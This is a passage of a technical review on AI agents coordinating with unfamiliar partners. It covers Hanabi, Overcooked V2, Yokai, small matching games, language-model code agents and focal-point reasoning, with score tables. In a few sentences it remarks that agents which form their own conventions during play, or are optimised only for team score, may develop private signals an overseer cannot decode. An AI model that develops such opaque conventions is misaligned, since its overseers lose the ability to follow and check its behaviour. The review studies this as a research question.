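Level 1 of off-belief learning shows that a team can score nearly 21 points in Hanabi without any conventions. The two best methods, off-belief learning and that of Cui and colleagues, are too close to rank when paired with Clone Bot, which imitates human players. Cui and colleagues measured 16.00 for off-belief learning, slightly below their own method, but the original study measured 16.76. Both methods score about seven points lower with Clone Bot than with partners trained the same way.

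Success in Hanabi also doesn't carry over to every game. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) collects scores from the game Yokai. Off-belief agents averaged 4.5 with themselves and 2.8 with agents from other training runs, while other-play agents reached 4.8 with agents from other runs.

### Practising with many different partners

An agent can also prepare for unfamiliar partners by training with a large and varied pool of other agents, but such a pool is hard to obtain. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a simple method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starts and saved each one before training, when it earned half its final reward, and at the end. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 saved policies, which stayed fixed.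 The agents developed different conventions because they started differently, and their earlier versions added less skilled partners to the pool.

The clumsy partners in the training pool mattered most. In Overcooked, agents that had trained with them made 10.6 deliveries per game with a model of human players, while agents that had trained only with fully trained partners made 4.7. With an untrained partner, the first group made 8.6 deliveries and the second made 1.0. Strouse and colleagues also ran a study with 114 people, in which fictitious co-play agents scored higher than agents from an earlier method that used an imitation of human players as the training partner. The participants also preferred playing with the fictitious co-play agents.

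Thirty-two independent runs may still end up with similar habits, so other methods reward partners for being different. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) cites two such methods from 2021. Trajectory diversity, by Lupu and colleagues, adds a bonus when the agents in the pool produce different courses of play. Maximum-entropy population, by Zhao and colleagues, rewards the entropy of the pool's average policy. If one car always keeps left and another always keeps right, each has an entropy of zero, but their average policy keeps left half the time and has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. Rewarding the pool's entropy therefore gives two competent drivers with opposite conventions, whereas rewarding each car's own entropy would make both choose sides more randomly.

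A partner can also be different in useless ways, for instance by never cooking. *GOAT*, the method in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), addresses this by training a neural network on the play of cooperative agents. The network learns to turn a short list of numbers into a partner, so new numbers give new partners. The designers then freeze the network, and a second program searches for numbers that produce partners with whom the agent falls furthest short of what was achievable. The agent trains with those partners. Freezing the network prevents it from producing partners that sabotage the game or cooperate only after a secret handshake, as an unrestricted opponent would soon learn to do. It also rules out useful partners that are too different from the ones the network learned from.

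Training with a pool of partners helps if the next stranger resembles one of them, but there is no way to check this beforehand. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this resemblance matters. They paired 30 Hanabi agents in all 900 combinations and counted how often the new partner would have taken the same action as the agent's training partner. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. Replacing a fifth of the training partner's actions with random ones raised scores with strangers for all three training programs they tried. For the weakest program, the average score between agents from separate runs rose from 7.70 to 11.38.

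Poor coverage in training can look like a clash of conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. Alice presses any one of several buttons, and an odd-numbered or even-numbered bulb lights up depending on the animal. Bob can identify the animal from the bulb whichever button she presses, so they don't need a convention. Self-play agents still fail with strangers, because each Bob has seen only the bulbs that his own Alice uses. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random is right every time.

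Gessler and colleagues found that the original Overcooked has much the same problem. They started training games from situations that had arisen between different agents, but still trained each agent only with itself. In a kitchen built around a long counter, the average score with unfamiliar partners rose from 59 to 140. In another, where players must pass items to each other, it rose from 138 to 193, 8 points below the score with training partners. So a good part of fictitious co-play's success in Overcooked may come from seeing more situations, which weakens the evidence that it handles conflicting conventions.

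### Working out the partner's type during play

Ad hoc teammates commonly keep a list of partner types, each a rule for how a teammate might act, and update the probability of each type with Bayes' theorem:

P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) / P(action)

Suppose a rescue robot joins an unfamiliar one. The newcomer thinks that its teammate is either a *sweeper*, which enters the nearest unsearched room 90% of the time, or a *listener*, which follows sounds and passes the nearest room 70% of the time. It begins with a probability of 0.5 for each. The teammate passes the nearest room. A sweeper would do this with probability 0.1 and a listener with probability 0.7, so

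P(listener | passes) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.875

If the teammate passes another nearby room, the probability rises to 0.98, and the newcomer can take over the rooms a listener would neglect.

The update is risky when no type on the list is quite right. If a type gives an action a probability of zero and the teammate takes it once, the type is ruled out for good, even if it had predicted everything else perfectly. A vague type that predicts almost nothing survives. In 2017, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, replaced Bayes' theorem with a gentler rule in their algorithm, PLASTIC:

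new weight ∝ (1 − η × (1 − P(action | type))) × old weight

The constant η is at most 0.5, so one wrong prediction can at most halve a type's weight before the program rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 0.5, the first observation above would raise the listener's probability only to 0.61. This limit makes PLASTIC learn more slowly but keeps it from discarding a good type by mistake.

PLASTIC learns its teammate types from experience. One version learns to predict the moves of past teammates and plans its own moves around those predictions. The other learns a complete policy for each past team and uses the policy for whichever team the current one most resembles. Barrett and colleagues tested the first version on a 20 by 20 grid where four predators hunt one prey. With one kind of teammate whose behaviour it knew, the agent's team caught the prey 14.47 times in 500 steps, compared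 with 2.60 times when the agent simply copied its teammates. In further tests with more than 40 unknown teams written by independent developers, the new teammates were similar enough to past ones for PLASTIC to adapt quickly.

A PLASTIC agent needs to see the whole situation and what its teammates do. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) removed that requirement. Its agent sees only part of the scene and keeps a probability for each combination of team and task. But somebody had to write out every combination as a table, which limited the method to a few thousand states. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tables with a neural network that learns from recordings of earlier games to identify the team and task. The agent then blends the policies it has learned for each combination, weighting them by these probabilities. The method handled grids with up to 970,200 states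 without the agent ever seeing its teammates' actions.

Ribeiro and colleagues call the results near-optimal in at least 10 of 12 settings for both versions of their agent, but their scale is generous, running from 0 for a random player to 1 for the original teammate. In one setting, the agent's team took 34 steps and the original team took 9, which still scores 0.94 because a team with a random player took 412. More importantly, the tests covered only teams the agent had already met, and not the harder case of a stranger who fits no known type. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) instead estimates what a partner is capable of.

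Inference also takes time, so it is no help in games with a single move, such as the lever game.

### Under-coordination

An agent can be so cautious with unfamiliar partners that it rejects conventions that would help both sides. Chirra and colleagues say that existing methods *under-coordinate*, meaning that agents trained with them settle on fixed strategies and do not form conventions with a new partner during play.

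Suppose Alice and Bob play the cat-and-dog game ten times and learn the result after each round. If Alice removes the barrier every time, they earn 50 points. If she uses the light from the start and sticks to one code, Bob has to guess in the first round, and they earn 0 on average. He learns the code from the result, and they earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90. A level-1 off-belief agent cannot do this, because it keeps treating the light as random no matter how often the code has worked.

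An agent can pick up a convention during play only if training has given it a rule for doing so. In fictitious co-play, the training partners' policies are fixed, so the agent learns to follow their conventions but never has to get a partner to follow its own. Type inference lets an agent select a convention from its list but not create one. An agent that could create conventions would be a more useful partner but harder to oversee, because someone who had not watched from the start could not work out the new convention from the task alone.

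Gessler and colleagues designed Overcooked V2 to test for this ability, among others. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. The recipe changes at random, and a sign shows it to one cook but not the other. The designers built three kinds of kitchen around this gap:

- *Grounded coordination.* The informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, at a small cost. This is a longer version of the cat-and-dog game.
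- *Test-time protocol formation.* There is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can try a signal and keep it if it works.
- *Demo cook.* There is no button or feedback. The informed cook has to show the recipe by starting to cook it.

The table gives average scores in the simpler kitchen of each kind, first with the training partner and then with agents from other runs. Scores can be negative because agents lose points for wrong deliveries. "More situations" is self-play with the varied starting situations that worked well in the original game.

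| Method | Grounded | Test-time | Demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| More situations | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Seeing more situations no longer closes the gap in these kitchens, so they test more than coverage. In the test-time kitchen, no method averages more than 6 points with strangers. Fictitious co-play does poorly even with itself, perhaps because its agents have only learned to follow and are unused to a partner that also follows, although Gessler and colleagues also note that their pool of partners was small. They did not test off-belief learning, but expected it to do well with the button and struggle without it. Policies that language models write as code have since scored far higher in all these kitchens.

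The second recent test measures whether agents can adopt conventions that people already use. In the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2), agents play Hanabi with bots that imitate human players from the website hanab.live. These players follow the H-group conventions, a published set of strategies for giving and reading hints. The organisers released only 3,079 human games for training. They keep the bots on their own server and limit registered researchers to 1,000 games with them, so nobody can train an agent to fit the bots. A second, optional task is to predict human moves in unseen games. Because the test covers only one community of experienced players, a good score does not guarantee success with beginners.

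Chirra and colleagues tested several of the older methods with two of these bots and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that players wrote to follow the most basic H-group conventions.

| Method | With itself | With other runs | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |

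When paired with bots that imitate people, agents from high-entropy training do no better than agents from ordinary self-play, even though high-entropy training nearly solves Hanabi by the usual measure. Off-belief learning does much better with these bots, but it also fails with Will-Hanabi, an agent that scores 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself. Human players solve this problem by reading the conventions before they play. The networks these methods train have no direct way to take in a written convention, but a language model can read one.

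## Can language models coordinate with unfamiliar partners?

A designer can give a language model the rules of a task in ordinary words, tell it that its partner will be a stranger, and add a written convention if there is one. Two studies from November 2026, which share two researchers, reach nearly opposite conclusions about how well models then coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro often fail in tiny games that each test a single coordination skill. Chirra and colleagues found that newer models do better with strangers in Overcooked V2 and Yokai than any earlier method in their comparison.

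### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A *text agent* reads the rules, its role and the events so far, and replies with one action. A *code agent* reads the rules and writes a program that plays every role. It writes the program in one pass, without running it. In the prompts, the researchers told both kinds of agent that they would play with independently built partners and should aim to be compatible with them.

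To save money, the researchers tested text agents on all nine games with only two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, and paired each with a copy of itself. A game counts as a failure if the score is at or below a threshold, such as 0 in Cat and Dog.

| Game | What the players must do | Failures, Grok 4.1 Fast | Failures, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal an animal for free or pay to show it | 53% | 9% |
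| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play a similar game for ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, with scrambled signals | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card when one code is best | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card when two codes are equally good | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a gap that fits one | 0% | 2% |
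| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that pay off together | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Agree on one of five equal levers within ten rounds | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues classify both models as failing often in every game except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. "Often" is a strong word for Grok's 4% failure rate, which is two games out of 50, but the games are so simple that a reliable partner should hardly ever fail. These failures also occurred between copies of the same model, so differences between models did not cause them.

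### Rival "natural" conventions

In Cat and Dog, removing the barrier guarantees 5 points, while signaling with the light either wins or loses 10. When Hayler and colleagues paired different models, the average scores were well below 5.

Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" to mean cat. In one game, playing as Alice, it reasoned that neither meaning had an inherent advantage, but that taking an action is usually paired with the first option, and cat came first. GPT-5.2, playing as Bob, reasoned that a light is an active warning and so naturally means dog. Either meaning would have worked if both players had used it, but they used different ones and lost 10 points. GPT-5.2 never considered ending the game for 0.5 points.

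Some models did something worse than picking an arbitrary code. Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information, however Bob interpreted it.

The code agents mostly looked for a convention in the order of the words. Many matched "cat" with "on" because they treated each as the first word of its pair. Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they matched "cat" with "off". Their programs averaged 9.75 points when paired with themselves, 2.41 with programs from other runs of the same model, and −0.51 with programs from other models.

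Models also chose incompatible signals in Ad-Hoc Conventions, a game where Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob whether the blue or the red lever is correct. Grok followed the order in the prompt, which listed blue before red and square before circle, so a square meant blue. Gemini sorted both lists alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 used a square for "same lever as last time" and a circle for "the other one". Code agents averaged 96 points when paired with themselves and 25 with other models' programs. They could have scored 50 with nearly any partner by giving up points to show the lever in every round.

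### The pull of word meanings

Ordinary reinforcement learning agents cannot easily use the meanings of labels. Hayler and colleagues found that using these meanings can help or hurt coordination. Two versions of Tiny Hanabi show both effects. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C, and the second player sees that choice before acting. If both play B, they get 8 points whatever the cards are.

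In the Fixed version, two codes always earn 10. The first player can use A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. An agent that ignores the labels has to take the safe option, which earns 8. Nearly all the code agents came up with matching A to 1, and programs from different models averaged 9.53 when paired.

Programs from different models averaged only 6.48 in the original version, which should be easier because the payoffs alone determine the best code. Only one code always earns 10, and it uses A for card 2 and C for card 1. The average was low because some programs chose this code based on the payoffs while others still matched A with 1.

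Hayler and colleagues then built a lever game to test this conflict. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another has a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably followed the payoffs in this game and the others like it.

Text agents used the cards' meanings well in Hint-Guess, where one player shows a card to point out a target in the other's hand. They did about as well as people, who succeed 75% of the time, and mostly gave the hints a person would. But their failures were unlike those people would be likely to produce. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a card identical to the target, but Grok 4.1 Fast, the guesser, picked a different card because it had sorted both hands and matched the cards by position. The code agents relied on sorting schemes like this throughout and did poorly.

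### More capable models were not always better

Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played Cat and Dog correctly. As Alice, they removed the barrier, and as Bob, they ended the game when they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, did much worse than Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 75% of trials, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6% to 11%.

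Longer reasoning also had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often concluded that a shared convention existed. However, Claude Opus 5's rate of removing the barrier rose from 0% at low effort to 74% at high effort, and Grok 4.5's rose from 26% to 49%.

The wording of the task also affected the results, although it should not have. Calling the signals "red light" and "blue light" instead of "on" and "off" made the GPT models remove the barrier more often and the two small models less often. Translating the task into German changed the results too, and would reverse any code based on alphabetical order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

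### A shared text of principles

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text of general principles that independent developers agree to give their agents. It is the kind of general idea that Treutlein and colleagues wanted designers to be free to share.

The handwritten version tells the agent to reject any action or policy that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent tests for this by asking whether an equivalent signalling convention could replace this one, and whether players in the same position could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, the light code fails the first test because "on means cat" and "on means dog" are interchangeable, while removing the barrier passes.

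With this text in the prompt, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 5 in every game of Cat and Dog. All 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 also scored 5 in each of their five games. Worked examples of good coordination in three other games helped much less, if at all. The text lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five.

The text also made the agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, both models now gave up points to show the lever in every round and scored exactly 50. Without the text, they had failed occasionally but averaged 95.80 and 82.71, because they could reuse a code they tried in the first round for the other nine. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% as the two copies each waited for the other to go first. Its average score still improved from −150 to −16, because waiting loses far fewer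 points than a collapse.

Code agents benefited less from the text. It raised their average score with other models from −0.51 to 4.46 in Cat and Dog and helped in the game with the red arrow, but in most games it did not close the gap between self-play and cross-play. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed it lowered the score from 9.53 to 7.10, probably because it led the models away from an alphabetical code that had worked.

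Hayler and colleagues would rather agents be too cautious than too confident in a private convention. That is sensible for two cars in a tunnel, but two agents that work together for a month would lose a lot by never settling on a shorthand.

They also had a program search for a better text. GPT-5.4 proposed edits, and the program kept versions that made separately written policies more compatible in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The final text was a single sentence telling the agent to prefer actions that stay reasonable under several interpretations by the partner. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent more than the handwritten version did, and it slightly raised scores when different models were paired.

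### When the partners can talk

One might expect these problems to disappear if the agents could simply discuss what to do. The maze study by Davidson and colleagues suggests that talking creates problems of its own. They tested 32 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, on mazes of six by six squares. Each partner's map hid about half the squares. The partners had to agree on every move and had up to 50 turns, but they could write in any form they liked. The score was

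(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest path and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. Reaching the goal scores 1, and ending up further away than the start scores less than 0.

Simple misunderstandings help explain why models did worse with a copy than alone. In one conversation, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. The second copy then rejected a move to an open square because it checked a different square on its own map.

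Results also depended on which model spoke first. Paired with copies of themselves, OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39. Together they averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation but 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it listed every square with its coordinates, explained where the numbering started and asked for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a first step, and o3 partly copied that style and planned only a few moves ahead.

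Davidson and colleagues paired o3 with a weaker model, let o3 write the opening message, and then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. That single message raised the score substantially. It could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the weaker models had already been talking.

Familiarity with the partner had some effect, as the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.36 and 0.39 with copies of themselves. Paired with each other, they averaged 0.32 when Gemini opened the conversation and 0.28 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

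### Letting the model test its code

Chirra and colleagues used different models and a different procedure. They gave each model a *coding harness*, a standard set of tools for editing files and running programs, such as Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. The model had up to two hours to write a policy, play test games with it and revise it. It had no access to the simulator's source code, the internet or other runs. Each run began from a differently worded prompt, and the finished program played without further help from the model.

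The instructions asked for a policy that would do well with independently written partners, but the official test games paired it only with itself, so the model had to judge for itself which version would suit an unfamiliar partner. Claude Fable 5.1 got around this limit by writing its own partners to test against. In one run, it built partners that used different signalling conventions, found that some could not read its signal, and made the policy switch to another signal if the partner seemed confused. It then tested the policy with partners that worked at half speed, to check that it would not mistake slowness for confusion.

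The table gives average scores in the six kitchens of Overcooked V2, with policies from other runs of the same method or model.

| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
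| Test-time, wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo, simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo, wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |

Most of these scores are close to what the policies earned when paired with themselves. The largest exception is Claude Opus 5 in the wide test-time kitchen, where the average fell from 209 to 120. In the simple grounded kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's policies averaged 138 when paired with themselves, less than the 154 of ordinary self-play teams, but their average barely fell with unfamiliar partners.

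In Yokai, two players inspect and move face-down cards until each colour forms one connected group. With nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's policies averaged 7.3 when paired with policies from other runs, and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 7.0, compared with 4.8 for other-play. With imperfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 6.5 and Claude Fable 5.1's scored 6.9, while other-play learned almost nothing. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in 25 games of the imperfect-memory version. With sixteen cards, both models' policies reached 8.0, while ordinary self-play scored 0.

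Policies from different models also worked together. In every tested version of both games, they scored higher than the best earlier method did when its separate training runs were paired with each other. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the best pair. Because different companies built these models, this is stronger evidence of coordination with unfamiliar partners than pairing repeated runs of one program. The models may still have learned many of the same habits from similar text.

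Remembering solutions from published work may also have helped the models, but it cannot account for most of the result. When Chirra and colleagues asked about the benchmark, both Claude models in this test could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any, and no model could draw one exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where policies from separate runs averaged between 45 and 77 when paired, while ordinary self-play agents averaged 31 and 36.

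### Forming a convention during play

Earlier methods never averaged more than 23 with unfamiliar partners in the test kitchens, where only one cook sees the recipe and no button reveals it to the other. The new policies succeed because their code contains rules for building a convention.

In one policy by GPT-6 Astra, the informed cook places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient its partner adds to the pot. The informed cook reuses markers that led to the right dish. If nothing happens, it tries another marker, and if the partner starts reading the markers differently, it discards what it has learned. If the marker changes after cooking has begun, the uninformed cook can take this as a correction and set the dish aside instead of serving it.

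In other policies, one side does most of the adapting. In one by Claude Fable 5.1, the informed cook always stands on the left for one recipe and on the right for the other. Its partner starts with 17 possible explanations of what it sees, including that the signals mean nothing, and updates the probability of each after deliveries.

These agents avoid the excessive caution of off-belief learning and of Hayler and colleagues' shared text. An overseer can read the agents' adaptation rules in advance because the programs are short, averaging about 180 lines for GPT-6 Astra and 320 for Claude Fable 5.1. But the code does not reveal which signals a pair will end up using, because that depends on the partner.

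### Following conventions that people wrote

Chirra and colleagues also gave the models the written rules for the most basic H-group conventions in Hanabi. These are the resulting average scores.

| Policy | With itself | With other runs | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
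| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid of GPT-6 Astra's code and a neural network | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Even without the text, both models scored far higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the specialised learning methods, none of which reached 6 points. With the text, both models came close to 21.05, the bot's score when it plays with itself. The text made little difference when the models played with the AH2AC2 bots, which imitate human players, and slightly lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score.

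In games with three players, GPT-6 Astra's policies also learned the *finesse*, in which a hint to one player leads another to play a card that nobody has hinted at. They completed 32% of the available finesses with the text and none without it. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could not turn the text into a working program, and its average score when playing with itself fell from 13.82 to 1.54.

The programs still scored below trained networks when playing with themselves. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of beliefs over a long game. They therefore trained a neural network by self-play with a penalty for departing from the program's choices:

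Loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × imitation loss

The imitation loss is the average of −log π(a), where a is the action the program would take and π(a) is the probability the network gives it. This penalty steers self-play towards a convention that people use, and the network learns to play well within it. The hybrid did better when paired with Will-Hanabi than two copies of Will-Hanabi do together.

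### The effect of the objective

Chirra and colleagues repeated the Overcooked V2 experiment but this time instructed the models to maximise only the policy's score when paired with itself. They kept the models, tools and time limits the same.

Under this instruction, stronger models wrote teams whose members scored higher together, but whose scores fell more when they were paired with unfamiliar partners. Under the original instruction, stronger models wrote policies that scored higher with unfamiliar partners. Even the weaker models could write teams that played well together, so poor play alone does not explain their low scores with unfamiliar partners.

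Greater capability therefore made the models better at producing whichever kind of policy the designer requested, but it did not make the policies more compatible in general. A firm that asks a stronger model only for the highest team score should expect more specialised private conventions.

### The model, the testing, or both?

To find out why their results differed from those of Hayler and colleagues, Chirra and colleagues also had three models write policies in a single pass without tools. The table compares average scores when policies were paired with policies from other runs.

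| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one pass / revised | GPT-5.6 Sol, one pass / revised | GPT-6 Astra, one pass / revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time kitchen, simple | 26 / 8 | 69 / 155 | 119 / 155 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 0.3 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 4.7 | 5.7 / 7.3 |
| Hanabi | 7.0 / 13.2 | 15.7 / 18.7 | 18.9 / 19.4 |

Both changes mattered, but the model mattered more. GPT-6 Astra's untested code beat the best reinforcement learning method in nine of ten tasks, all except Hanabi. It also beat GPT-5.6 Luna's revised code in all three tasks in the table. Luna's score in the test-time kitchen fell after revision.

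Testing often improved the two stronger models' policies a lot. Over all three models and ten tasks, revised policies beat one-pass policies in 25 of 30 comparisons. The gain came from seeing how a policy played and correcting it, rather than from the tools alone. The first version a model wrote with the tools, before it had any test results, beat the one-pass version in only eight comparisons. Hayler and colleagues' code agents could not test and revise their programs, and some of these programs scored badly even when paired with copies of themselves. DeepSeek V3.2's programs for Brittle Bridge, for example, averaged −598.

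The prompts may also have contributed. Both studies warned the models about incompatible conventions, but Chirra and colleagues also told them not to assume that a partner shared their strategy, roles or signals. This instruction comes close to a coordination-friendly definition, and they did not test its effect separately.

The games also differ. An episode of Overcooked V2 lasts hundreds of steps, which gives partners time to recover from a misunderstanding, while Cat and Dog allows each player one action. Playing safe also sacrifices less of the reward in Overcooked V2, where showing the recipe loses 5 points and a correct delivery earns 20. In Cat and Dog, removing the barrier loses half of what a correct guess earns. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both studies. It rarely removed the barrier in Cat and Dog, yet its one-pass policies for the simple grounded kitchen averaged 130 with strangers.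 Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 on the nine small games, so nobody has shown whether they would still risk signaling with the light instead of removing the barrier.

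## How do copies of one model make the same choice without communicating?

Two copies of a model can make the same choice because the same weights tend to give the same answer to the same question. Each copy can also reason about what the other is likely to choose. People who have to match a stranger's choice depend mostly on this kind of reasoning, which economists and philosophers studied long before language models existed.

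### Focal points and precedent

Suppose two people each call heads or tails without talking, and they win a prize only if their calls match. The prize is the same for either side, so a player who looks only at the payoffs can only guess. Yet people usually win, because most of them call heads. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this game in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A *focal point*, or Schelling point, is the option that parties who cannot communicate each expect the other to choose. For two people trying to meet in Paris, it might be the Eiffel Tower. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each choose a number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

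David Lewis's account of convention deals with choices that people face repeatedly. A convention lasts because each person expects the others to keep following it. A driver keeps right because other drivers have kept right. Keeping right has *precedent*, meaning that it stands out because others visibly chose it before. Two strangers trying to call the same side of a coin can both choose heads without any such history. Language models, too, have a *default salience*, meaning what stands out to a model from its prompt and weights alone, before it sees what others did.

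Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested Schelling's idea in 1994. Some participants only had to give a valid answer to each question, while others earned a reward if a partner gave the same answer. The second group matched more often, so they were not just naming the first thing that came to mind. Mehta and her colleagues distinguished three ways to match. With *primary salience*, two players who have to name a flower may both name a rose because it comes to mind first. With *secondary salience*, a player names a rose because she expects it to come to the other player's mind first. With *Schelling salience*, she looks for a rule that picks out a single answer. If the players have to name a positive whole number, for example, "take the smallest" leads to 1, even if neither thought of 1 first.

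### The labels that other-play ignores

Heads has no advantage over tails except its name, so an other-play agent has to treat both sides alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove that in a matching game with n options, the only strategy that doesn't depend on the labels is to choose each option with probability 1/n. Two players who follow it win half of their games of heads or tails, and 1% of their games with a hundred numbers.

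Other-play can use the odd lever in the lever game as a focal point because its payoff differs from the others. Aharon and colleagues describe this kind of focal point by grouping the options that players regard as interchangeable. The nine levers with equal payoffs form one group, and the odd lever is in a group by itself. If only one option is in a group by itself, it is the focal point, whatever else the players disagree about. If there are several such options, the players must also agree on which of them stands out most, which requires a shared background.

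Other-play deliberately gives up this background, since independent designers may not share any labels. Hayler and colleagues similarly left the Matrix Game out of their main analysis because success in it depends largely on both players settling on the same arbitrary focal point, which they call the inverse of what zero-shot coordination tries to achieve. But two copies of a model learned from the same text and often receive prompts with the same wording. A test that scrambles the labels to imitate strangers will therefore underestimate how well copies can coordinate.

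### How often copies agree

Ballestero and colleagues measured this with 301 people in the United States and 16 language models. Their 12 open questions asked for things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One version of the task asked only for a valid answer, a second rewarded matching another player's answer, and a third rewarded differing from it. Each person saw one version. Each model answered every question 50 times in each version, with no memory of its other answers, so any two of its answers came, in effect, from separate copies.

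The agreement rate is the probability that two players give the same answer:

Agreement = Σₐ p(a) q(a)

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the first and second players, respectively, give answer a. For two copies with the same prompt, p and q are equal. A model that names Paris 60% of the time and Tokyo 40% of the time agrees with its copy in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. A model with no randomness in its answers would always agree with its copy.

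| Players | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies matched each other far more often than people did, but they were bad at choosing different answers. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time even when rewarded for differing. The models could vary their answers when told how. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Without that instruction, they rarely used an equally effective method. So if two copies have to split a job, with one searching the east wing and the other the west, something has to distinguish them, such as a different role in each prompt.

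### Agreement from habit and agreement from reasoning

In the first version of the task, matching earned no reward, so the agreement came from habit. Copies agreed more often in that version than people did when they were trying to match. Rewarding matches raised agreement by 14 percentage points among copies and 17 among people.

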